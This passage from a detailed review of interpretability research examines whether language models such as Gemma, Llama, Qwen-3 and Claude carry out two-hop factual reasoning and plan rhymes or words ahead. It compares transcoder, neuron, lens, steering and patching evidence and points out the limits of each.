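The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled ones, and came from outside all the groups with a relevant label. This control tests whether disturbing enough features in the right layers would produce almost any answer. Over all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic groups succeeded on 72.8% and random features on 0.7%. Alaska, Maine, Nevada, New Hampshire and Vermont rarely worked as targets, perhaps because Gemma seldom ranks their capitals first even without intervention.

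These figures are good evidence that the feature labels are meaningful. They are weaker evidence that the model reaches Austin through Texas, because each swap could change the city, the state, the capital or any combination, and a pair counted as a success if any of the seven combinations worked. Boosting "say Austin" features should produce "Austin" whether or not the model represents Texas. Birardi and Paulo also searched for a strength that worked, and most successful strengths were near 2.4 or 6.9 times the features' original activation. A competing shortcut would explain the need for such high strengths, as would a transcoder whose Texas features capture only part of the model's representation of Texas.

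The researchers extended the test to three other kinds of two-hop question. Swaps succeeded on 77.8% of pairs for questions about who wrote the book a character appears in, 41.7% for who founded the company behind a product, and 18.9% for a painter's first name. With random features, the success rate was at most 7.6%. They had refined their rules on pilot graphs and designed the method around state capitals, so the lower success rates on these questions may reflect the rules, the transcoder or the model's knowledge.

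### Raw neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

A Texas step in a transcoder graph could be an artifact of transcoders' bias towards tidy concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by tracing the model's own neurons. The method needs no trained features and has no error nodes, because neurons are part of the model and leave nothing out. All four authors work at the research organisation Transluce, and two are also at Stanford.

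Arora and colleagues dispute the usual objection that a computation spreads over too many neurons to follow. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong values. An MLP compresses the results from its neurons back to the size of the vector it received. Earlier work treated the entries of this compressed output as neurons, while Arora and colleagues used the values before compression.

To score a neuron $v$ on a prompt $x$, they multiply its activation by the effect that a small change in it would have on the output $m$:

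$$\text{score}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v(x)}$$

They compute this effect with the attention patterns and scaling factors frozen, as in an attribution graph, and also freeze the neurons' nonlinear parts. However, they use the original model's neurons and run all the final tests on that model.

They measured sparsity on a grammar task, where Llama 3.1 8B has to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" to match the subject. Having picked a set of neurons $C$, they set all others to their average values and calculated how much of the model's preference for the right form survived:

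$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average gap between the logits of the right and the wrong form, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron's activation replaced by its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen neurons suffice. The team also replaced only the chosen neurons' activations with their averages, which should destroy the preference for the right form if the set includes every important neuron. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. Circuits built from the compressed outputs had to be about a hundred times larger. Neurons therefore match sparse autoencoders on this task, but the team did not include transcoders in the comparison, and subject-verb agreement is a simple skill.

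They wrote 50 questions about state capitals for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and traced each one, keeping neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely answers. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They then selected 23 of these by hand, using automatically written descriptions, and sorted them into six groups that match Anthropic's: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

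Arora and colleagues knew the categories before they chose 23 neurons out of 257, so the match is less striking than they say, even though their model and method both differ from Anthropic's. Some of the labels are also loose. The Dallas group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas, so "Dallas" is hard to separate from "Texas". One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'".

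The interventions are better evidence. The team multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Intervening on any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, mostly in the way the group's label suggests. Suppressing the Texas group, which has only two neurons, made the model name the capital of a different state. As in the toy model, a large negative factor does not show how much a shortcut contributes, but a model that relied on the shortcut alone would not have reacted this way.

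They also tested one layer-23 neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions, rather than a single prompt. On most of them, scaling the neuron to some value between zero and twice its normal activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is a milder intervention than the negative multiples used elsewhere. It suggests that the state is available late in the network as a possible answer, and that a separate component favours the capital over it. The result does not show whether the model derived Austin from Texas or reached it directly from Dallas.

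### Where the answer leaves the word "Dallas"

These experiments show little about where in the sentence the two hops take place. Attention has to carry whatever the model computes at "Dallas" to the last word, "is", where the model makes its prediction. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, Boston University, 2026) traces this movement with a method called ACC++, which identifies what makes each attention head attend to a particular word. Attribution graphs take those attention patterns as given.

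Before normalisation, a head's attention from a destination word $d$ to a source word $s$ is $x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s$, where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the vectors at the two words and $\Omega$ is a matrix of the head's own weights. ACC++ splits $\Omega$ into channels, each of which matches one direction in $x_d$ with one direction in $x_s$. It then splits the vectors into the contributions of earlier attention heads and MLPs, and removes those contributions from individual channels, most important first, until the head no longer attends to the source word. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this for each earlier head gives a circuit, using one run of the model and no replacement model.

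The paper traces Anthropic's prompt, with "The" capitalised, on Gemma-2 2B. According to the paper, the model recognises Dallas as a city from the word's initial vector, and combines "capital" with "is" at the end of the prompt. The MLP in layer 17 then adds a signal at "is" that makes a head in layer 18 attend to geographic associations, which are present at "Dallas". This head moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt, and two later MLPs and another head reinforce it.

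No step in this account is named Texas. That would count against the two-hop claim if the trace covered everything, but Franco and colleagues state that ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP's output. If the MLPs at "Dallas" turned Dallas into Texas and then Texas into Austin, the trace would show only the final result, as it would if the model had memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The names of the signals are also uncertain, because a language model writes them. When Franco and colleagues tested over 22,000 signals in Gemma-2 2B on a different task, only 31% of the descriptions fitted the signal's own contexts reliably better than random contexts.

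*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) looks for the middle step at the word "Dallas" itself, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3 4B, which has 34 layers. The paper presents a viewer that translates the model's activity at any word and layer into likely words and lets the user edit that activity. The viewer offers two translations, or lenses. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector, as if the model stopped there. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change at that layer affects the output on average over many texts, so it also detects information that the model will use later. The J-lens comes from a 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and others. Gurnee and Lindsey also worked on the original claim, so the check uses a tool from two of the same researchers, but it uses no transcoders.

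The team wrote 46 questions about U.S. cities in the form of the Dallas prompt and 51 about cities and countries elsewhere. Gemma answered 25 of the U.S. questions and 30 of the others correctly, and the results cover only those. Many of its wrong answers gave the intermediate step, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich.

On the Dallas question, the J-lens ranks "Texas" among its top five words at "Dallas" from layer 6. At the last word, "Texas" appears at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. Across the U.S. questions, the state becomes readable at the city at a median of layer 7, and at the last word the state appears before the capital in 92% of cases. With the logit lens, the state is not readable at the city until layer 22, fifteen layers later than with the J-lens.

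Zahedi and colleagues then tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. To swap Texas for California, they took the vector $h$ at one word and layer, removed the part along the J-lens direction for Texas, $d_{\text{T}}$, and added $s$ times that amount along the direction for California, $d_{\text{C}}$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d_{\text{T}})\,d_{\text{T}} + s\,|h\cdot d_{\text{T}}|\,d_{\text{C}}$$

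An edit with $s=4$ at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the model's answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). The table gives the share of city pairs for which such edits produced the new capital.

| Edit | U.S. cities | World cities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city's name, J-lens direction | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap, logit-lens direction | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city instead of the state or country | 65% | 85% |
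| Swap the state or country at the last word | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random edits of the city's vector never succeeded. So the middle fact strongly affects the answer in an open model, as it did in Claude, and changing one word's activity at one layer is enough to show this. However, the edit used a strength of 4, the setting at which a pure bridge and a mixture gave indistinguishable results in the toy model. Swapping the city does not give clear evidence about the shortcut either, because a swap made early enough would also change the state.

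The last row of the table shows why reading activity without intervening can mislead. "Texas" can be read from the model's activity at the last word, but replacing it there hardly ever produces the new state's capital. On the Dallas question, the replacement makes the model answer "California". Texas seems to act there as a rival answer rather than a step towards one, which fits the halfway mistakes and the single neuron in Llama that switched the answer from capital to state. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state at the city's name.

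They also located the move to the end of the prompt by copying a word's whole vector from the Oakland question into the Dallas question. Copying at the city's name changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25, where copying at the last word began to work. ACC++ put the move in layer 18 of a 26-layer model. Both layers are about 70% of the way through their models, so the two independent methods, which share no transcoders, roughly agree.

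For cities outside the United States, the J-lens showed the capital at the last word no later than the country in 77% of cases. The paper compares this with a memorised shortcut from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer in 98% of these questions, more often than for U.S. cities, and a pure shortcut would not respond to that swap. The model may complete both hops at the city's name and pass the result on, or it may have a shortcut that a swap at four times the normal strength overwhelms. Repeating the swap at increasing strengths, starting from normal, would help distinguish these explanations.

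### Answers that appear before the middle fact

Early studies of two-hop questions suggested that a model works through the hops in order, finding the bridge in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested whether that order holds for longer chains. They ran two open models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, on MQuAKE, a collection of questions that need up to four facts. Their main analysis covers questions that the model answered correctly and for which it also knew each individual fact.

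They used a technique called Patchscopes to see what a vector contains. They took the vector from one word and layer and inserted it into a different prompt, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in turn and then leaves a blank for the vector. If the model mentioned Texas when it continued the text, they counted Texas as decodable at that word and layer. They then compared the earliest layer at which the bridge (Texas) is decodable at the subject (Dallas) with the earliest layer at which the final answer (Austin) is decodable at the last word.

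In Llama 3, the final answer to a four-hop question became decodable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It also shows up question by question:

| Hops in the question | Usable questions (Llama 3) | Answer decodable before the first bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

The paper's claim that two-hop questions show no inversion is true on average. In Llama 3, the bridge appears at layer 4.6 and the answer at 10.1. But in more than a third of the individual two-hop questions, the answer appears before the bridge, so even for questions like the Dallas one, the bridge only tends to come first, with many exceptions. In GPT-J, the averages do not invert even for four hops, with the first bridge at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5, so the evidence for inversion in the averages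 comes from Llama 3.

The layer at which a fact becomes decodable is weak evidence for the order of the reasoning steps. Zahedi and colleagues' two lenses detected the same fact fifteen layers apart, while the gap in Llama 3 is little more than one layer. Patchscopes is also noisy in the early layers, where the generated text may name a common country or city by chance. After Liu and colleagues filtered out generations that had little to do with the question, the inversion in four-hop questions on Llama 3 remained, though in one version it shrank to less than one layer.

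They also tested whether the early answer has any effect. They ran the model with random noise added to the subject, copied the damaged activity at one word and layer into a normal run, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, damage to the early layers at the end of the question did more harm than damage at the subject, and the harm grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the stronger model, damage at the subject mattered much more. The inversion is therefore clearest in Llama 3, where the early activity at the end of the question matters least.

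Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that a model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant one. An answer that appears early can tip the choice, particularly in a weaker model or on a longer question. On this account, shortcuts are the cases where the early answer alone decides the output. Llama 3 gave the wrong answer to 420 two-hop questions even though it could recall both facts, compared with 609 that it answered correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer question sometimes fails to trigger a fact that the model recalls when asked directly.

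This does not refute the original claim about Claude, because Lindsey and colleagues reported a shortcut alongside the two steps and made no claim about longer chains. The inversion results do undermine the picture readers may take from a simplified diagram, in which Dallas, Texas and Austin activate one after another and each depends only on the one before. The model may already represent Austin as a possible answer before it has finished computing Texas, and later computation may confirm or override that answer. In that case, the graph's arrow from Texas to Austin represents one of several influences on the answer, and its size on one prompt is a poor guide to its size on the next.

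## Rhyme planning in Gemma and Qwen, traced with learned features

The Dallas question has a one-word answer, so any middle step has to happen within one prediction. A rhyming line is written one token at a time, with the rhyme last. The model could write the line without having chosen an ending and find a rhyme when it gets there, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues call these improvisation and planning, and they concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans.

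### The rabbit in Claude's couplet

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers then built an attribution graph for the word "rabbit". They expected it to show improvisation, with rhyme features and meaning features combining at the end of the line.

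Much of the graph runs through the newline token between the two lines. Features at the end of "grab it" feed features for the rhyme sound, which feed features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features are active on the newline, before the model writes the second line, and arrows lead from them to "say rabbit" features just before the rhyme. The candidate features are not specific to poetry. For example, one that the team used for "green" activates on that word in many kinds of text.

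The team then intervened at the newline in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed, according to Anthropic's public post. To check the location, they suppressed both candidates and injected "green" at each token of the couplet in turn. Only the intervention at the newline changed the final word.

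A planned word that shapes the words before it is a stronger sort of plan than one that only affects the end of the line, so the team also built a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features on the newline appear in that graph too, where they promote features for comparisons. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude switched to a transition that suits "habit".

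These experiments concern one couplet. For a broader test, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a poem that begins "There once was a bot named Claude" continued "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the lines listed as an example for "rabbit" ends in "hare" instead. The 70% measures how well an injected word can control a line, not how often Claude plans a word by itself. The team found planned-word features in only about half of the poems.

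### Forward planning and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen define the two halves of this claim. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens. It plans forward if it has an internal representation of some word $t$ that causes it to write $t$ beyond the next token, at position $n+k$ with $k > 1$. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write words in between that lead up to $t$. They count a model as planning only if it does both.

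Their example is the phrase "The capital of Texas", which a model continues with "is" and then "Austin". The model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This meets the definition of forward planning. There is no backward planning, because any model that knows English would write "is" next whichever city followed, so Austin has not shaped the sentence.

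Merely decoding "Austin" at the word "Texas" would show even less, because the model might never use what the decoder finds. Much of the earlier work trained a probe on a model's activations and treated success at predicting a later word as enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens from a model that is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting needs no plan.

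They also tried this on a real case, giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduces an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with a macro F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B at nearly every layer. They then replaced the activity at that token in every layer with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually kept its own. The model could still look back at the rest of its own prompt, so the test does not exclude a plan spread over several words. It does show that a probe can predict a word well from activity that has little control over that word.

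### Gemma-2 2B on the carrot couplet

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," which rhymes, although "crunchy" describes a carrot better than a habit.

Their test for planning uses features from sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. A feature has to pass two criteria to count as part of a plan for a future word $y_m$:

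- Future-token encoding: the direction that the feature writes, $W_l[f]$, has $y_m$ among the words it promotes most. The researchers check this by applying the logit lens to that direction.
- Precursor influence: subtracting a multiple of that direction at an earlier token $t$ changes what the model writes on the way to $y_m$ and removes $y_m$ itself.

In symbols, the subtraction replaces the vector $x_{l,t}$ at layer $l$ with

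$$x'_{l,t} = x_{l,t} - \alpha\, W_l[f]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model then writes the rest again. The next token $y_n$ must change, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ must change, and $y_m$ must disappear. A feature that promotes $y_m$ but matters only at the last step, just before the model writes the word, counts as improvisation.

Testing every feature at every position would take too long, so they select the features that matter for the next token, keeping enough to recover at least 60% of the model's prediction. They group the selected features that promote the same future word, about 50 to a group, and steer each group as a unit.

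On the carrot couplet, no set of features passed both criteria at any point in the line. The researchers then examined the features behind the word "habit". One group responds to sounds such as "/t/" and "/et/", and another to words about compulsion such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the final step. The researchers' working hypothesis is that sound and theme combine late to determine the word, which is the mechanism Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

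The negative result is informative but narrow. The criterion of future-token encoding asks for a feature that promotes the word "habit". A feature for the "-abit" sound would fail it unless "habit" ranked among its top words, even if the model had been carrying that sound since the first line. The test could therefore miss a planned rhyme that was not yet a planned word. Other limits come from the instrument:

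- The autoencoders cover only the outputs of the MLPs, and Google trained them on the base version of the model, not the instruction-tuned version that wrote the couplet.
- The feature set for "habit" contains about 26,000 entries, each a feature at one position. By the paper's description, at most 32 features per layer are active at any token, or 832 across the 26 layers. So 26,000 is about what one would get by taking every active feature at 31 tokens, roughly the length of the couplet. Someone who reads a set that large has a lot of freedom in choosing which groups to describe.
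- That set has to recover only 60% of the prediction, and an important feature could be in the remainder.
- The introduction to the experiments promises several couplets, but the results cover one.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of Claude's poems, so one Gemma poem without them would not show that Gemma differs from Claude.

### Gemma-2 2B on programming tasks

Nainani and colleagues got a different result on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. They ran the same procedure on the first 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma solves. It labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. Some cases were ambiguous because the future token already appeared in the prompt, or because steering made the output nonsensical.

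One task is to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the mark, the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so Gemma writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. When the model is about to write the comma after `marks`, features that promote "1" are already active, the earliest at the word `sorted`. This meets the criterion of future-token encoding. When the researchers steered against these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The result, `sorted(marks)`, sorts the pairs by subject name and fails the exercise. Steering changed the next token and the words after it, and the "1" never appeared, so the case also meets the criterion of precursor influence.

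They think the model writes the comma because it plans to write the "1". But the disappearance of the "1" adds little evidence, because the model can't add an index once it has closed the bracket. Anything that made the model close the bracket early would also remove the "1". The features might represent "sort by some key" in general, with "1" as one of the words they promote. The paper reports no control that applies the same intervention to random features, which would have shown how often a strong intervention breaks the code in this way.

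A comparison with the base model gives somewhat better evidence. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On an exercise about tetrahedral numbers (the sums 1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), it had features promoting the "2" that the correct formula needs and others promoting a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct one. An arbitrary disturbance often breaks a program but seldom repairs one. Even so, a model that loses its preference for a wrong symbol may simply fall back on the next most likely formula, with no plan involved. (For the same exercise in the instruction-tuned model, the main text gives "2" as the suppressed token and the appendix gives "1", so it is unclear which features the researchers steered.)

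The procedure found candidates for planning in code but none in the poem, for the same model. So whatever the right name for the code cases, the negative result on the couplet did not come from a test that can never give a positive one.

### Qwen-3 and the choice between "a" and "an"

Choosing between "a" and "an" takes a plan only two words long, because a writer has to know how the next word begins. In an online discussion of Anthropic's post, someone writing as one of the researchers gave an example that the paper had left out. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude begins its answer with "An" because the next word will be "astronomer".

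Hanna and Ameisen turned this idea into a full test of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6B to 14B parameters. A typical prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Of their 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an".

All the models nearly always wrote "a" where it belonged, which is easy because "a" is far more common than "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models wrote "a" every time, and only the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. When the researchers supplied the right article, even the smaller models often produced the intended word, so they did not fail for lack of vocabulary.

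The graphs show features for the planned word, such as "accountant", already active at "is". These activate features that promote "an". To test this across the whole set, the researchers picked out planning features by rule. A feature counted if it was active at "is" and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They then intervened in two ways:

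- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set its planning features to zero. This hurt performance on the "an" cases and made almost no difference to the "a" cases.
- Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied its planning features by five. This greatly improved the "an" cases, including in the 4B and 8B models.

Zeroing random features occasionally did harm, and boosting them did not help. Zeroing is the more convincing intervention because it removes something the model was using at normal strength. Boosting shows only that the features can produce "an" when amplified.

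Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, through a learned pairing of the two words, by repeating the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped. The planned word therefore acts mostly through other features, including the ones for "say an". The model might still treat "an accountant" as one long word, but Hanna and Ameisen argue against this using their other main task, where a model completes a sentence about dogs that go away with "there is 1 dog left" or "there are 3 dogs left". The verb depends on a number that comes after it, and "is 1" is unlikely to be a fixed unit. The smallest models write "there are 1 dog", although they get the number right.

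The finding does not carry over everywhere. In Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the noun, the models had few planning features and the interventions had almost no effect. In Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that fits the noun, replacing the planning features with those from another sentence produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. The Chinese test used only ten sentences because the researchers' Chinese was limited.

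### How Qwen-3 finds its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen next used couplets to test planning over a longer range. They had the 32B model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as "betrayal and trust", to avoid lines the models might have memorized. Each model then wrote a second line. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", and the 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing." The 14B model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels also count.

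The attribution graphs trace the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, they show little sign of the rhyme at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active. These make the model attend back to the last word of the first line, where "end of line" features mark its position, and copy its rhyme sound. The copied sound then promotes a word that fits.

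The graphs leave out what directs attention, so the researchers tested that by steering. The table lists the results for models larger than 0.6B.

| Features changed | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "End of line", boosted | early in the second line | The line stops too soon |
| "End of line", pushed negative | after the rhyme | The line runs on |
| "End of line", pushed negative | end of the first line | Rhyming falls from 100% to below 20% |
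| "Near end of line", boosted | early in the second line | The rhyme comes more than two tokens early |
| "Near end of line", pushed negative | throughout the second line | Rhyming falls from 100% to below 20% |

Rhyming starts at 100% because they used only couplets that had rhymed. They also found the five attention heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the "near end of line" features. When they redirected that attention to the start of the text, rhyming fell again, though by less.

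This mechanism closely resembles improvisation, since the model looks up the sound when a rhyme is due. Even so, it passes a steering test for forward planning. The researchers suppressed the rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line, multiplying them by −3, and added the rhyme features of another, randomly chosen couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if matching vowels are counted. Without steering, the 14B model rhymes only 60% of the time.

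The experiment shows that these features control the rhyme, but this is a modest form of planning. The first line is already in the prompt, so changing the model's record of it naturally changes what the model copies later. Any memory of the prompt that affects a later word would meet the definition of forward planning. The claim about Claude differs because it includes backward planning.

### The test for backward planning

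If a model writes towards a rhyme, the words it chooses on the way should suit that rhyme better than other words would. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen compared two versions of the second line, one the model wrote normally and one it wrote while they steered it towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each version, gave it back to the model, and let the model supply the ending with the steering on or off.

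| Unfinished line comes from | Steering at the end | Rhyme counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal writing | On | New | Same rate as in the next row |
| Steered writing | On | New | Same rate as in the previous row |
| Normal writing | Off | Original | Nearly 100% |
| Steered writing | Off | Original | About 60% |

Backward planning predicts that the steered line makes the new rhyme easier to reach, so the second row should exceed the first, but it does not. The bottom two rows look more favourable to backward planning, because the original rhyme became harder to reach from the steered line. But the researchers had kept only couplets where the normal line led to a rhyme, so selection partly explains the figure near 100%. They conclude that there is no strong backward planning, even in the 14B model.

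This test could miss a plan for several reasons. The most important is that it measures whether a line allows any rhyme from a family, and most families are large. If a model planned to end on an "-ight" sound, for example, almost any line would leave room for "night", "light", "sight" or one of many other words, so planning ahead would make little difference to the score. Anthropic's carrot line is harder because few common words rhyme with "grab it", and a line has to be set up for "rabbit" or "habit" to fit. A test on rhymes with few options would be more likely to find backward planning if it exists.

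The steering may also have targeted the wrong features. The selection rule picks features that activate on short word fragments with the same opening vowel or closing consonant, because Qwen-3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" through separate vowel and consonant features. The researchers say the rule finds mostly genuine rhyme features but misses a fair number. By design, it also excludes features for whole words, which are what Lindsey and colleagues found at the newline in Claude. A planned word could therefore have survived the steering and kept the middle of the line from changing.

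Steering did change the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original after fewer shared tokens than lines produced by ordinary random sampling. Nainani and colleagues' criterion of precursor influence would count this change as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen also ask whether the new words prepare for the new ending. Some of the disagreement about whether small models plan is therefore about how much a change in the middle of a line proves.

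### Words that arrive a little early

A few of the 14B couplet graphs look more like the one from Claude. In these, a feature that promotes one particular word is active before the model reaches that word. For example, a "say night" feature is active before the model writes "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that the models use such "say X" features to plan short phrases. To test this, they boosted features found in the poems while the models continued fragments of children's stories, which don't lead toward any particular word. They then checked whether the word appeared, whether the text stayed coherent, and whether the model had adapted the words before it.

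Sometimes the model's wording changed to lead up to the planted word. In one story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night", where "in the" sets up "night". Boosting a "dream" feature produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". This happened more often in larger models, but only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs passed all three checks.

This is the best evidence of backward planning in the Qwen-3 poems, but it is weak. The features occur in a small minority of couplets, the effect depends on the steering strength, and one of the researchers' hypotheses is that the features boost familiar phrases that end in the word. A model that has learned "in the night" as a phrase may produce it whole without working back from "night". The planning in "an accountant" also spans only a word or two. Both findings suggest that Qwen-3 models up to 14B plan ahead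 over a phrase but seldom over a line.

### The line break again, with cross-layer transcoders

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, used cross-layer transcoders, the kind behind the Claude graphs, and repeated Anthropic's experiment of steering at one position after another. The two studies above did neither. He worked with models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card: Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, and Qwen-3 at 0.6B and 1.7B. He tried seven combinations of model, public transcoder set and rhyme.

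He first gave the models four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme. Intervening on one token at a time, he suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and injected one for a different word. As in Claude, the intervention worked at a single position, but here it was the end of the text, right before the rhyme (in one weak case, one token earlier). It had no effect at the line breaks. Even at the end of the text, the injected word became a likely continuation in only two of the seven combinations, with a probability of 48% in Gemma and 85% in Llama.

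A model has little to plan when only the last word of a poem is missing, so he also cut the poems off at the last line break, steered the models there, and let them write the whole last line. The table shows what happened to the injected word.

| Model (features in the transcoder set) | Lines that open with the injected word | Lines that end in the injected rhyme | The same without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
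| Gemma-2 2B (426,000) | 703 of 720 | 38 | 21 |
| Gemma-2 2B (2.5 million) | 366 of 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B (524,000) | 470 of 540 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B (16,000 per layer) | 1 of 180 | 2 | 0 |

When Jacopin injected "around" into a poem whose third line ended in "about", Gemma wrote "Around the town, she went about." It used the injected word immediately and kept the original rhyme, whereas Claude had put the injected word at the end of the line in 70% of poems.

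How Jacopin found his features may explain part of the contrast. Lindsey and colleagues took theirs from a graph, where they were already active on the newline. Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote, so he was likely to find ones that make a model say a word immediately. Almost none of them were active at the newline before he steered. He writes that no software for building graphs with these transcoders was available on consumer hardware, although Birardi and Paulo had built their Dallas graphs with the same 2.5-million-feature set. A graph of one of his poems might have turned up different features.

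He tried to close this gap by checking every feature active at the line breaks and counting those that promote the coming rhyme. They were no more common there than in the middle of a line, apart from negligible differences in three of the Qwen-3 combinations. The count covered one poem per combination and would miss a plan in features that do not promote the rhyme word directly. A further test on Gemma used activation patching and no transcoder. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. Gemma-2 2B now has negative results from autoencoder features, cross-layer transcoders and activation patching.

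The evidence is less clear for the larger Gemma-2 9B. Maar and colleagues describe a sparse-autoencoder feature in this model that activates on words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was also active on the newline after the first line, where a plan would be useful, but not on the newline after the second, where the rhyme is already complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B showed no such pattern. The Gemma feature is active at the same place in the poem as the "rabbit" features in Claude, but it represents a family of rhymes rather than a chosen word, and its activity alone does not show that the model uses it.

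## Rhyme planning tested by steering and patching

A transcoder or an autoencoder can reveal a plan only if it has a feature for it. Two studies from 2026 instead work directly on the models' activations. Maar and colleagues steered 23 open models from one rhyme to another and concluded that planning is universal in models with at least about one billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui of Stanford University replaced activations in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found only one that relies on a rhyme stored at the line break, where Claude's plan appeared to be. The measurements in the two studies mostly agree, although their conclusions appear incompatible.

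### A steering vector for a rhyme

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight". For each family, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines of couplets. The team used 85 of them to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They studied Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models with 1B to 32B parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions.

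To steer from family 1 to family 2, the team records the model's vector $x_i^{(\ell)}(p)$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ for every first line $p$, averages it within each family, and takes the difference:

$$s^{(\ell,i)}_{1\to 2} = m\left(\frac{1}{|P_2|}\sum_{p\in P_2} x_i^{(\ell)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{p\in P_1} x_i^{(\ell)}(p)\right)$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two sets of 85 lines, and $m$ is a multiplier that the team set to 1.5. (The paper's formula omits the division, although its text describes averages. With 85 lines per family, sums would make the vector 85 times too long.) Averaging mostly cancels out differences in topic and metre between individual lines, which should leave a direction for the difference in rhyme. While the model writes the second line, the team adds this vector at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it.

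Gemma-2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

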